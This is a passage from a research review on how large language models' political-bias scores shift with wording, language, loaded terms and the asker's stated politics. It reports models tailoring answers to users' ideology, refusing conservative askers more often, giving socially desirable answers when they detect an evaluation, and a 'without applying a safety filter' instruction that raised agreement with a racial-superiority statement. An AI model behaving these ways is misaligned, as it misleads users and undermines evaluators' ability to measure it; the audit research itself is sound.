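| Official PCT disclaimer added | Most runs slightly closer to the centre |
| Free-text answer before choosing | −0.65 economic, −0.72 social; both intervals include zero |
| Reasoning mode instead of ordinary chat (Qwen only) | −0.33 economic; −0.20 social, with an interval that includes zero |
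| Told to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" (chat only) | −0.01 to +0.81 economic, +0.59 to +3.12 social |

The free-text comparison calls for caution because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two formats. In the free-text version, the model first wrote an answer, then picked the option closest to it. When the written answer ended with an explicit stance, the chosen option agreed with it 95 percent of the time, so the second step mostly worked.

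When Qwen models reasoned before answering, their scores varied much less across prompts. The typical standard deviation on the social axis fell to 56 percent of its value in ordinary chat. The economic score also moved left, so the smaller spread is not simply a more precise measurement of the same position. The two modes also used different temperature settings, so reasoning alone may not be responsible for these changes.

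The instruction about the safety filter was meant to be another neutral way to introduce the task, but it raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-option scale, and with one about the efficiency of one-party states by 1.22. Agreement with the statement on astrology also rose, by 1.20 steps, which suggests that the models agreed with whatever they read. Agreement is the authoritarian answer to both political statements, which helps explain the shift on the social axis.

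### Asking in another language

Language is the most studied of these changes, but its neutrality is also the hardest to guarantee. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the PCT. They put each item in a separate call, at temperature 0.5, and ran the whole test four times. Each cell below gives the economic coordinate, then the social one.

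| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

All 15 positions are left of centre economically, and all but one are libertarian. The exception is GPT-3.5 in French, which is also almost five points to the right of its English score, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 moved left. The ranking of the models is much less stable than their quadrant. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swap places when the language changes from English to one of the others. Qwen-2.5 is economically the most left-wing of the five models in English but only the fourth in French, because three others move past it while its own score hardly changes. Some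 swaps mean little because several models are almost tied in English.

A shift between languages could come from the model or from the translation. To check, Levy Yeyati and colleagues machine-translated the English test. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 items differently from the official one. Of the 13 shifts that had been robust, meaning they did not depend on a few particular items, 12 remained robust and kept their direction, so the official translations do not explain the general pattern.

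The results held up less well when they paraphrased the test in all three languages by translating it into German and back. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish, which had been 2.1 points with the official wording, disappeared. Four of the five models now scored clearly further left on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, whereas only Mistral Large had done so before. Much of this change probably comes from the English scores, because the paraphrase moved four models' English economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. These shifts are as large as most of the differences between languages, although they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. A second political quiz also showed differences between languages, but not for the same models or always in the same direction.

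Earlier studies differ on how much language matters. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues' summary, Helwe and colleagues tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language spread positions about two and a half times as far as assigning the model a nationality did. Weeber and colleagues used 239 voting-advice statements in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. They had screened 15 models and tested only the six that passed robustness tests. This may explain part of the disagreement, since a model whose answers stay stable under paraphrasing is more likely to give stable answers under translation too.

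Debevc and colleagues doubt that a shift in scores between languages means the model has absorbed the political culture of each language's speakers. In their data, a model told to answer as a left-libertarian stayed nearest the left-libertarian region in every language, and Slovenian or Persian moved scores by about as much as French or German. They think that models apply one broadly shared political map, and that translation and tokenization shift the scores by a fraction of a point.

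### Language against model in free text

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write short passages on 14 topics in 16 languages instead of answering a questionnaire. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral, each from a different prompt. This gave them nearly 74,000 passages. A prompt might ask for a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and supporting environmental policies. A neutral prompt would replace "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

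They then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each cell, they trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, and applied it to the neutral ones:

$$\text{score}(x) = 2\,\sigma(x^{\top}\hat{\beta}) - 1$$

Here *x* is the embedding, β̂ is the vector of the classifier's learned weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of +1 means that a neutral passage reads just like the model's own case in favour, and −1 means that it reads just like the case against. A cell's neutral point is its average score. Because the extremes come from each model's own passages, this measure does not place models on a left–right scale. If a model wrote all three kinds of passage with the same left-wing slant, its neutral point would not reveal that slant.

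| Source of variance | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.0% | – |
| Language combined with topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Language alone | 1.0% | 8% |
| All terms involving the model | 1.4% | 12% |

The headline result is that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model, because language explains 62 percent of the systematic variance and model choice explains 12 percent. But all systematic variance is only 12 percent of the total. Most of the language effect depends on the topic, so no language leans consistently for or against. The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. The pattern does not obviously follow culture. It showed no significant correlation with the World Values Survey on any of the 11 topics that could be compared, although 16 languages are too few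 to rule one out.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88 percent of variance within cells to the wording of the prompts. Random sampling cannot account for much of it, because the share hardly changed when they regenerated the neutral passages of five models at temperature 0 (86.8 percent, against 87.3). But some of it could be scoring error, since the classifier's scores for single passages correlated at only 0.34 with human ratings, while two human raters correlated at 0.64. Prompt effects shared by all the models explain at most 45 percent of the variance within cells. The rest is a mix of noise and each model's own reaction to a wording, so 88 percent is better read as an upper limit on prompt sensitivity.

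The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics with a mean correlation of 0.61, so the pattern is not noise. However, all 11 models received the same translated phrases, so a poor translation would have affected them all alike. As a rough test of this, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Word choice alone could therefore produce a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

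Amayuelas and colleagues also had another language model judge whether each model had argued both sides of a topic equally well. It marked 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs as uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. In the uneven pairs, it rated the "for" side as better argued 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. This held for all 11 models. On these three topics the "for" side is the one that the left usually takes, at least in Western politics, although Amayuelas and colleagues avoid reading it that way. The overall rate depends heavily on the judge. A different one marked only 2.8 percent of a subset of the pairs as uneven.

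These results seem to clash with those of Sakhawat and colleagues, who found that model identity explained over 90 percent of the variance in PCT scores across ten versions of an instruction, but the two studies measured different things. Sakhawat and colleagues reworded only the instruction, in English, and compared totals over 62 items, where the quirks of single answers tend to cancel out. Amayuelas and colleagues scored single passages, changed the subject matter and genre along with the wording, and measured each model against its own extremes. The share of variance explained by model identity also depends on the mix of models and prompts in a study, and it usually falls when the prompts are more varied.

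### A stable side and a loose coordinate

The left-of-centre average persists under most of these changes. Faulborn and colleagues found no model that was clearly on the right. Debevc and colleagues found that the larger models they tested leaned left-libertarian on average across hundreds of configurations. Chance effects of wording are unlikely to explain a tendency that persists across 14 languages and every order of the options. The tendency could still be partly due to the PCT itself, which most of these studies use.

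The exact coordinate is much less reliable. A different language or paraphrase can easily move it by half a point to two points, so a one-point gap between two models, or between two versions of the same model, is weak evidence of a real difference if it was measured with one prompt in one language.

### Instability and accommodation

Replacing letters with numbers favours neither side, so there is no reason to expect the score to move in a particular direction. Accommodation should move the score towards the side that the prompt or the user has signalled. The instability under neutral changes is therefore not evidence that models adapt to their users. Averaging over more neutral configurations makes the size of accommodation easier to measure but does not remove it.

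Prompt sensitivity and accommodation to the user's politics can occur separately, so low prompt sensitivity is no evidence against accommodation. Suppose one model's score varies by two points with the wording but averages the same for conservative and liberal users. Its score is hard to measure, and its users get somewhat arbitrary answers. Suppose another model's score doesn't change with the wording but moves three points to the right for every conservative user. That model passes every test of paraphrase and option order, yet it systematically gives people different answers according to their politics.

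Researchers decide in advance which changes are neutral, and they are sometimes wrong, as with the instruction about the safety filter. Language is the most difficult case, because a question in Thai very probably comes from someone in Thailand. A model that answers differently in Thai may be reacting to the likely asker as well as to the words. Debevc and colleagues suggest testing this by varying the language and a stated country independently.

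## Experiments that change the political wording of the question

Political opponents often use different words for the same thing, so the wording of a question can reveal the asker's politics. An auditor can write the same question in each side's language and compare the answers. If the model accommodates the asker, its answer should move towards the side whose language the question uses. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this movement "ideological mimicry" and built a dataset and test procedure, POLI-SHIFT, to measure it.

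### Loaded terms and loaded premises

POLI-SHIFT has two treatments that change the question. One swaps contested terms inside an otherwise identical sentence, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". The other adds a premise that one side of the debate tends to accept. The table paraphrases some of the items.

| Treatment | Pro-side version | Anti-side version |
|---|---|---|
| Contested terms (UK) | The UK should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | The UK should give military aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation" |
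| Premise, multiple choice (US) | Immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits | Immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from American workers |
| Premise, free text (US) | How do immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits? | How does immigration lower wages and take jobs from American workers? |

"Pro" and "anti" are fixed labels for the two sides of each issue, with "pro" broadly the liberal side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reviewed candidate items generated by a language model. OpenAI's bias test also varies the slant of its questions, using five levels.

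### From one pair of answers to an average

Each answer gets a stance score from 1 to 5, where higher is closer to the pro side. In an invented example, a model answers the pro version of the Ukraine statement five times, with scores of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, and the anti version with 4, 3, 3, 4 and 3. The averages are 4.8 and 3.4, so the contrast for this pair is 1.4 points. POLI-SHIFT has five pairs for each topic in each country. If the other four contrasts are 0.6, 0, 1.0 and 0.5, the average for Ukraine in the UK is 0.7. The model's overall effect is the average over all 23 combinations of topic and country:

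$$F = \frac{1}{23}\sum_{c=1}^{23}\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\bar{Y}^{\,\text{pro}}_{ci}-\bar{Y}^{\,\text{anti}}_{ci}\right)$$

Premises do not come in matched pairs, so for them *F* is the average of the five pro items minus the average of the five anti items. With either treatment, a model that reacts to wording at random will have an *F* near zero, because its shifts cancel out.

A model gives 1,150 answers per treatment and format, but the significance test treats them as 23 observations, one for each combination of topic and country. Even these overlap, since questions about climate policy in Australia and the UK probably get similar answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that groups the data by topic.

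### Ten models, ten topics and three countries

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The main analysis covers seven models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.6. The team later added three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, none of which is its developer's strongest. These three and Qwen ran with their reasoning modes off.

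Six topics appear in all three countries: climate, immigration, LGBT+ rights, healthcare, Gaza and Ukraine. Abortion appears in the US and Australia, gun control only in the US, Brexit only in the UK and Indigenous rights only in Australia. The reference prompts are questions from each country's national election study and avoid partisan terms and premises.

The models answered the loaded questions in two formats. In multiple choice, they picked a point on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In free text, they wrote up to 50 words, and three LLM judges (Gemma 3, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) scored each text with its model and condition hidden. Each text's final score was the median of the three. On a sample of 200 texts, this median correlated at 0.85 with the consensus of three human raters from the research team.

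The three judges are also among the ten models tested, and their own multiple-choice answers moved by 1.19 to 1.28 points when the terms changed, more than those of any other model except DeepSeek. They might therefore give a lower score to a text that repeats the phrase "the Kiev regime" for its vocabulary alone. The human check makes a large error of this kind unlikely for the open-weight models, but it did not include texts from the closed models, on which the judges agreed with each other much less.

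### How far the answers moved

Averaged over all ten models and both formats, loaded terms moved the stance by 0.74 points and loaded premises by 1.14, on a scale where "agree" and "strongly agree" are one point apart. The table breaks these effects down by model type and format, using simple averages across models.

| Treatment | Open-weight, multiple choice | Open-weight, free text | Closed, multiple choice | Closed, free text |
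|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Loaded premises | 0.76 | 1.68 | 0.66 | 1.22 |

All 40 combinations of model, format and treatment produced statistically significant effects in the predicted direction. In the stricter test, 38 remained significant, and the exceptions were the multiple-choice premise effects for Command A and Gemini. This consistency is hard to explain as ordinary prompt sensitivity, which would have moved some models the other way.

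The preregistered prediction that effects would generally be stronger in free text than in multiple choice failed. Premises had larger effects in free text for eight of the ten models, but terms had larger effects in multiple choice for nine. Which treatment has the larger overall effect therefore depends on the format. In multiple choice alone, terms moved the answers more than premises (0.92 points against 0.73).

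An average shift could come entirely from models agreeing a little less strongly, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted reversals, the pairs in which changing the terms moved the answer across the neutral midpoint. Reversals occurred in 16.9 percent of pairs for the open-weight models (24.0 percent in multiple choice and 9.8 percent in free text) and in 4.2 percent for the closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, a rate close to that of a typical open-weight model, while the other two reversed on at most 0.9 percent each.

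The free-text reversal rate is the least certain of these numbers. For the open-weight models, it ranges from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on the judge, because a small difference in how a judge scores hedged answers can move many of them across the midpoint. The average shifts depend much less on the choice of judge.

The effects of contested terms were almost the same in the three countries but varied widely by topic. They were largest for Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01) and smallest for immigration (0.28), although "illegal" and "undocumented" are probably the best-known pair of contested terms in American politics.

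Compared with the election-study questions, pro-side versions moved the stance by +0.74 points and anti-side versions by −0.23. Models may accommodate liberals more readily than conservatives, but some of the asymmetry could come from the choice of items, because the premise items, at least, are different statements from the survey questions.

### A sensible answer to a different question

Loaded terms are rarely exact synonyms for the terms they replace. Calling an invasion "unprovoked" makes a claim about who started the war, which bears on whether to help the country under attack. A careful person might therefore support aid a little more strongly when the question includes the word. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues assumed in their preregistration that swapping terms would leave the meaning unchanged. They now concede that it may not, claim only that models are sensitive to politically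 loaded wording, and count whatever the words imply as part of the political signal.

This only partly weakens the finding. Both versions of the Ukraine statement concern the same policy in the same war, which the model's training data presumably covers at length. If the model had a settled view on military aid, the asker's name for the invasion should hardly change its answer. The effect is small for immigration, where both labels clearly refer to the same people. This is some evidence that differences in meaning contribute to the effect on other topics, though the topics also differ in many other ways.

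The experiment also doesn't show how the wording affects the answer. A model might treat the loaded description as information, or it might infer the asker's politics from it and adjust its answer accordingly. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by attributing the loaded term to someone else and stating the asker's own politics independently.

The objection is much stronger for premises in multiple choice. Agreeing that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and agreeing that immigration lowers wages are compatible opinions. The scoring makes this worse. Write *a* for a model's average agreement, from 1 to 5. POLI-SHIFT reverses the scores for anti-side statements, so their stance score is 6 − *a*, and the effect becomes

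$$F = a_{\text{pro}} - (6 - a_{\text{anti}}) = a_{\text{pro}} + a_{\text{anti}} - 6$$

The result depends only on the model's total agreement with both sets of statements. For the open-weight models, it is 4.29 + 2.47 − 6 = 0.76. A model that answered "agree" to everything would score 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, a larger effect than any model in the study showed in this format. A model that firmly accepted the pro statements (4.5) and rejected the anti statements a little less firmly (2) would score 0.5 without any change in its position. Contested terms avoid this problem because agreement counts as pro-side in both versions, so a general tendency to agree cancels out.

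Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice premise effect measures agreement with independent claims and cannot establish a change in policy preference. They add that the open-weight models agreed on average with both sets of statements in only 19.9 percent of topic-country combinations, and that these combinations produced 38.0 percent of the effect. The formula shows that the other 62 percent doesn't require accommodation either.

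The free-text questions contain a premise. Asking how immigration lowers wages assumes that it does, so a direct answer will sound as if it accepts the claim. These questions produce the study's largest effects, up to 2.21 points for Mistral Large. The effects matter in practice because people do ask such questions and a model could challenge the premise before answering. But they are weak evidence that the model's position on immigration policy has moved.

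### When one answer is correct

Political questions rarely have an answer key, so an auditor usually can't show that a change in a model's answer is a mistake. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on questions from law, medicine and finance, and on instructions for simulated robots. The facts of each case stay the same, so a model that changes its answer with the framing must be wrong at least once.

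Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In one legal item, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must identify the area of law. The correct answer is "courts", and "consumer" is a plausible wrong one. They introduced bias by naming an option in the question ("Is this a consumer question?"), adding a premise that pointed towards an option, or both.

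On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55 to 62 percent of the time. When the question named a wrong option, accuracy ranged from 27.5 percent for the weakest model to 61.0 percent for the strongest. Adding a misleading premise to such a question gave similar results (35.2 to 58.9 percent). With a misleading premise and a neutral question, accuracy was 67.4 to 85.2 percent, higher than with no premise. These premises evidently did little to mislead the models, so the results don't show that premises in general are harmless.

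*Framing QA* is relevant to political audits even though it contains no political items and its models had to answer immediately without reasoning. It shows that a slanted question can change a model's answer even when the two answers cannot both be right. Framing effects are therefore unlikely to occur only because models are responding sensibly to a different question. The results also fit the POLI-SHIFT pattern, in which premises had their largest effects when built into the question.

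### People change their answers too

Kamal and colleagues offer no human data or citation for their claim that framing does not affect people. The framings they tested were neutral instructions such as "Choose one of the following options" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". People may well ignore such slight differences, but the claim is wrong if it extends to the form of the question or to loaded words.

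Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, ran experiments on national samples of Americans to test choices every pollster faces, such as whether to ask people to agree or disagree with a statement or to choose between alternatives. Some wording changes mainly affected the overall percentages. Others, including changes in a word's tone, could also alter how strongly opinions appeared to be related to education. A well-known example from 1941 is that people are more willing to say no to "forbidding" something than yes to "allowing" it. Later experiments suggest that respondents hold similar attitudes in both cases but translate them into different answers. A model's answers could likewise shift without any change in its underlying position, if it has one.

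Political scientists distinguish equivalency frames, different labels for the same thing, from issue frames, which emphasize different considerations. These correspond roughly to POLI-SHIFT's terms and premises. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, studied both kinds in US opinion on immigration. In an article for The Hill, Ramakrishnan and Merolla wrote that the labels matter for immigrant voters but that how policies are framed has far more influence overall. YouGov's *What do Americans think about immigrants?* also found little difference between "illegal immigrants", whom 38 percent of Americans viewed unfavourably, and "undocumented immigrants", at 39 percent. The figure for "immigrants" was 22 percent.

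Immigration labels have a weak effect on people, similar to the one Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found in models. But their study had no human comparison group, and the surveys of people used different questions and scales, so these results don't show whether models are more sensitive to political wording than people are.

Framing effects can be consistent with good judgment. Druckman (2001) concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently, with only isolated exceptions, and some of the changes in models' answers may be reasonable too. But people use chatbots, unlike survey respondents, as a source of information, so a chatbot's adapting to their vocabulary can matter even when each answer is reasonable by itself.

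### Searching a prompt for the words that matter

POLI-SHIFT can only test words that somebody already suspects. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) instead start from a slanted output and search the prompt for the words responsible. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion), write articles from real news headlines. An automatic classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. Because the output varies, they generated ten articles per headline and kept the headlines that mostly produced right-leaning articles. The choice of right-leaning output was arbitrary, and the method would work the same way for left-leaning output.

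The search masks one word at a time with underscores and generates ten new articles each time. If fewer than half are right-leaning, the masked word counts as an explanation. It then masks combinations of the remaining words until it has five explanations or a minute has passed.

For a headline reporting that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had challenged Trump to a debate, eight of the ten articles OLMo wrote were right-leaning. Masking "Trump" reduced this to zero, but masking "to" reduced it to one. "To" has no political content, so the gap in the sentence must have changed what the model wrote. With only ten articles, the results can also change by chance. If a headline's true rate of right-leaning articles is 60 percent, fewer than half of the ten will be right-leaning in about one test in six even when the masked word has no effect, and the search repeats this test for every word.

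Lists compiled from many headlines are more reliable. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words most strongly associated with right-leaning output, which included names such as Netanyahu, and looked for them in headlines they had not yet analysed. When OLMo wrote articles for the 100 headlines richest in these words, 49.8 percent of the articles were right-leaning, compared with 38.3 percent for random headlines. Replacing the words with near-synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", reduced the share to 31.4 percent. This is good evidence that the association between these words and right-leaning output is real. However, the classifier is given only the finished article and may associate certain names and subjects with right-leaning outlets, so part of the effect could come from the classifier rather than from OLMo.

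The method also requires many articles, 110 for a ten-word headline before the search tests any combination of words. It also can't explain a model's default lean. If the output leans one way regardless of the prompt, masking words doesn't change the lean, so the search can't attribute it to any of them.

### Stating the asker's politics outright

The third treatment in POLI-SHIFT puts a short biography of the asker before the question. The asker might be a Black man in his 40s with a secondary education who is "liberal" in one version and "conservative" in the other. This is an asker cue, and because the question stays the same, differences in its meaning cannot explain a change in the answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied ideology, race, gender, age and education to produce 2,700 biographies, which they combined with 116 multiple-choice survey questions. They analysed eight models,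 excluding Falcon 3 because they had collected too little data for it and Gemini because it gave a usable answer to only 59 percent of the prompts.

All eight models shifted their answers towards the asker's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6, so one word about the asker had about as large an effect as loaded terms in the question. Depending on the model, ideology accounted for 10 to 37 percent of the variance that the other factors left unexplained, while no other attribute accounted for more than 2 percent. This gives only limited support to the preregistered hypothesis, which predicted that demographic details would also shift the answers.

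Six of the eight models moved further for liberal askers than for conservative ones, measured from their answers to askers described as ideologically neutral. Mistral Large, for example, moved +0.71 points for liberals and −0.26 for conservatives. A liberal starting point would not explain this difference, because a model that already leans liberal has less room to move in that direction.

Some models also refused conservatives more often. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 percent of prompts from conservatives, 16.2 percent from liberals and 11.9 percent from neutral askers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used only questions that it had answered for both liberals and conservatives, the gap between its answers to the two groups shrank slightly, to 0.58 points. The gap would have disappeared if all the missing answers had gone against the pattern, which is an extreme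 assumption. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often as liberals, but its gap would have been at least 0.77 points even under that assumption.

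## Experiments that change who appears to be asking

The biographies in POLI-SHIFT describe the asker without changing the question. Törnberg and Schimmel use the same kind of cue to question static audits. They argue that if a model adapts to someone who states a party, it may also adapt to someone whose politics it has to infer. This could affect static audits because the person who puts a long series of multiple-choice political questions to a chatbot is usually a researcher.

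### The same questions from six askers

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through an API, with no system prompt. In the first phase, an ordinary static audit, each model answered 1,643 questions from the PCT, the Pew Political Typology and Pew's American Trends Panel, for a total of 9,858 prompts. The second phase kept the PCT and Typology questions and the 500 panel questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Each model answered these 587 questions under six conditions, which added 21,132 prompts, for 30,990 in all. About 6 percent of the replies contained no usable answer.

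The question stood alone in one condition, and the other five differed only in adding a single sentence before it. Two of these sentences stated the asker's party, as in "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". Two identified the asker as a researcher at a think tank, either the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. The last identified the asker as a university researcher auditing AI. The table shows the results for the 500 panel questions as ranges across the six models.

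| Introduction | Questions answered more like Democrats | Change from no introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | up 10 to 17 points |
| None | 70–77% | – |
| University researcher auditing AI | close to the share with no introduction | at most 5 points either way |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | down 28 to 62 points |

With a conservative asker, all six models answered most of these questions more like Republicans. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 moved furthest, to 14–15 percent. On the PCT, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.26 to +0.73 and GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50. The think-tank introductions produced a weaker version of the same pattern. Random variation in the sampled answers explains very little of this, because the average shift under the conservative cue barely changed when Törnberg and Schimmel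 averaged four runs or set the temperature to 0.

### The imagined auditor

Törnberg and Schimmel compare this to interviewer effects in surveys, citing a 1988 study by Barbara Anderson and colleagues on how the interviewer's race affected Black respondents' answers about race. People also adjust what they say in ordinary conversation to the views they attribute to the listener. On this account, the model in a static audit responds as if a left-of-centre academic were asking, which partly explains a left-of-centre score.

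Törnberg and Schimmel chose the word "partly" because they accept that the models lean left under the prompts auditors use, and they don't claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt. They doubt that anyone can define a neutral prompt. A pollster can at least replace the interviewer with a form that people fill in alone, but any prompt to a chatbot implies that somebody wrote it.

The large shift under the conservative cue does not by itself show that the model leans left because it assumes the asker is progressive. Suppose a model has a left-wing disposition and also adapts when someone states a party. It will lean left with no introduction, move a little for a progressive and move a lot for a conservative. A model with no disposition that assumes an unidentified asker is progressive will do the same. To tell these apart, an auditor needs evidence about who the model assumes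 is asking when the prompt gives no clue.

### Eight to one or three to one

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one, which they see as a sign that the default asker is already left-wing. The ratio compares a fall of 0.081 in normalized Wasserstein distance from Republicans with a fall of 0.010 in distance from Democrats, and it is fragile because the second number is so close to zero. When they use the distance from Democrats for both, the ratio rises to about 13. When they average four runs, the progressive cue has a mean effect of 0.000, so there is no meaningful ratio.

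Measured in shares of questions, the asymmetry is only about three to one. Even this ratio overstates the difference in how readily the models move, because a model that already sides with Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions can move at most 30 points further toward them. At the midpoint of each range, the progressive cue produced about half of the largest possible shift in its direction, and the conservative cue about 60 percent.

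The distance measure has a ceiling of its own, as the invented survey item from the discussion of fixed questionnaires shows. Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Republicans 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. A model that answers "agree" is 0.75 from Democrats and 1.20 from Republicans. If a progressive cue moves it to "strongly agree", its distance from Democrats is still 0.75, so the measure records no shift. The model was already about as close to Democrats as a single answer can get. If a conservative cue instead moves it to "disagree", its distance from Republicans falls to 0.80, a recorded shift of 0.40. On the 30 most partisan questions, the progressive cue moved GPT-5 slightly *further* from Democrats (from 0.172 to 0.186), perhaps because the model overshot them in a similar way.

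The significance test adds less information than its *p*-value of .031 suggests. It treats each model as one observation and calculates how often random signs would give an average asymmetry at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Six models allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. All six asymmetries were positive, so only the actual combination and its mirror image are as extreme, which gives a *p*-value of 2/64 = .031. This is the smallest two-sided value the test can give with six models, and a far smaller asymmetry would have given the same value if all six models had agreed in direction.

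### A correlation that arithmetic can produce

The models that leaned furthest left with no introduction also moved furthest right for the conservative (*r* = 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel call this the "diagnostic signature" of accommodation, since a model with firm left-wing views ought to resist a conservative cue. But the baseline enters both sides of this correlation. Write *b* for a model's left slant with no introduction and *c* for its left slant under the conservative cue. The rightward shift is *b* − *c*, so

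$$\mathrm{Cov}(b,\; b-c) = \mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Cov}(b,c)$$

If *b* and *c* are unrelated and vary equally across models, the correlation between the baseline and the shift is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Noise alone would therefore produce a correlation close to the reported 0.80. The paper's exact measures differ a little from this simple version, but the baseline still appears in both. The sample also has only six models, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

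Models that start further left also move less for a progressive asker (*r* = −0.79), but this correlation has the same problem. Törnberg and Schimmel note that floor and ceiling effects would produce both correlations. They are right that the pattern is evidence against models resisting conservative cues, though the size of the shifts already shows that. The pattern provides no evidence about who the models assume is asking.

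### Whom the models take the asker to be

The most direct evidence comes from Törnberg and Schimmel, who had each model name the option the asker was hoping for before giving its own answer to the 30 most partisan panel questions. The Democratic option was the one whose support among Democrats most exceeded its support among Republicans in the Pew data. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent. They named the Democratic option 87 percent of the time for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one.

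This fits the imagined-auditor account well, but it also fits a simpler one. People who think an answer is plainly correct often assume that the questioner wants to hear it, and a left-leaning model could do something similar. Törnberg and Schimmel treat the replies as evidence of how the models interpret the prompt, but warn that a model's description of its reasoning may not match the computation behind its answers.

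In a second probe, the models described the likely asker in their own words. Of 353 usable descriptions, 94 percent mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), where the midpoint is 4, the models placed this person at 3.9 on average. Törnberg and Schimmel describe this as slightly left of centre and consistent with the first probe. The second probe is stronger evidence that the models imagine a researcher than that they imagine a left-wing one.

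The same study also replaced the researcher with an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. If the left lean were mainly a response to an imagined academic, the retiree should have drawn noticeably more conservative answers. Answers shifted away from Democrats by 0.032 for the retiree, 0.035 for the ordinary American and −0.008 for the student, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. GPT-5 fits the theory best, since the ordinary American moved it by 0.143, more than a fifth as far as the conservative did. DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly towards Democrats for all three. Most of the baseline lean therefore survives a change to a plausible non-academic asker, although two of the three introductions still mention a survey.

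### Recognizing a test

When the models described who was asking, 91 percent of their descriptions cited the multiple-choice format as evidence. So these models can infer that they are probably answering a survey. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) calls this a neglected weakness of closed-ended political questions and cites earlier work in which frontier models could distinguish evaluations from real use.

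It is much less clear whether models change their political answers when they recognize an evaluation. The nearest evidence comes from personality tests. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 moved their scores towards the socially desirable end of each trait when the context suggested an evaluation. Telling a model about the evaluation had about the same effect as putting five questions in one prompt, and larger and newer models showed more of the bias. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personas with known personality profiles and found the same distortion on agree–disagree questionnaires. The distortion shrank considerably when the models chose between two equally flattering statements.

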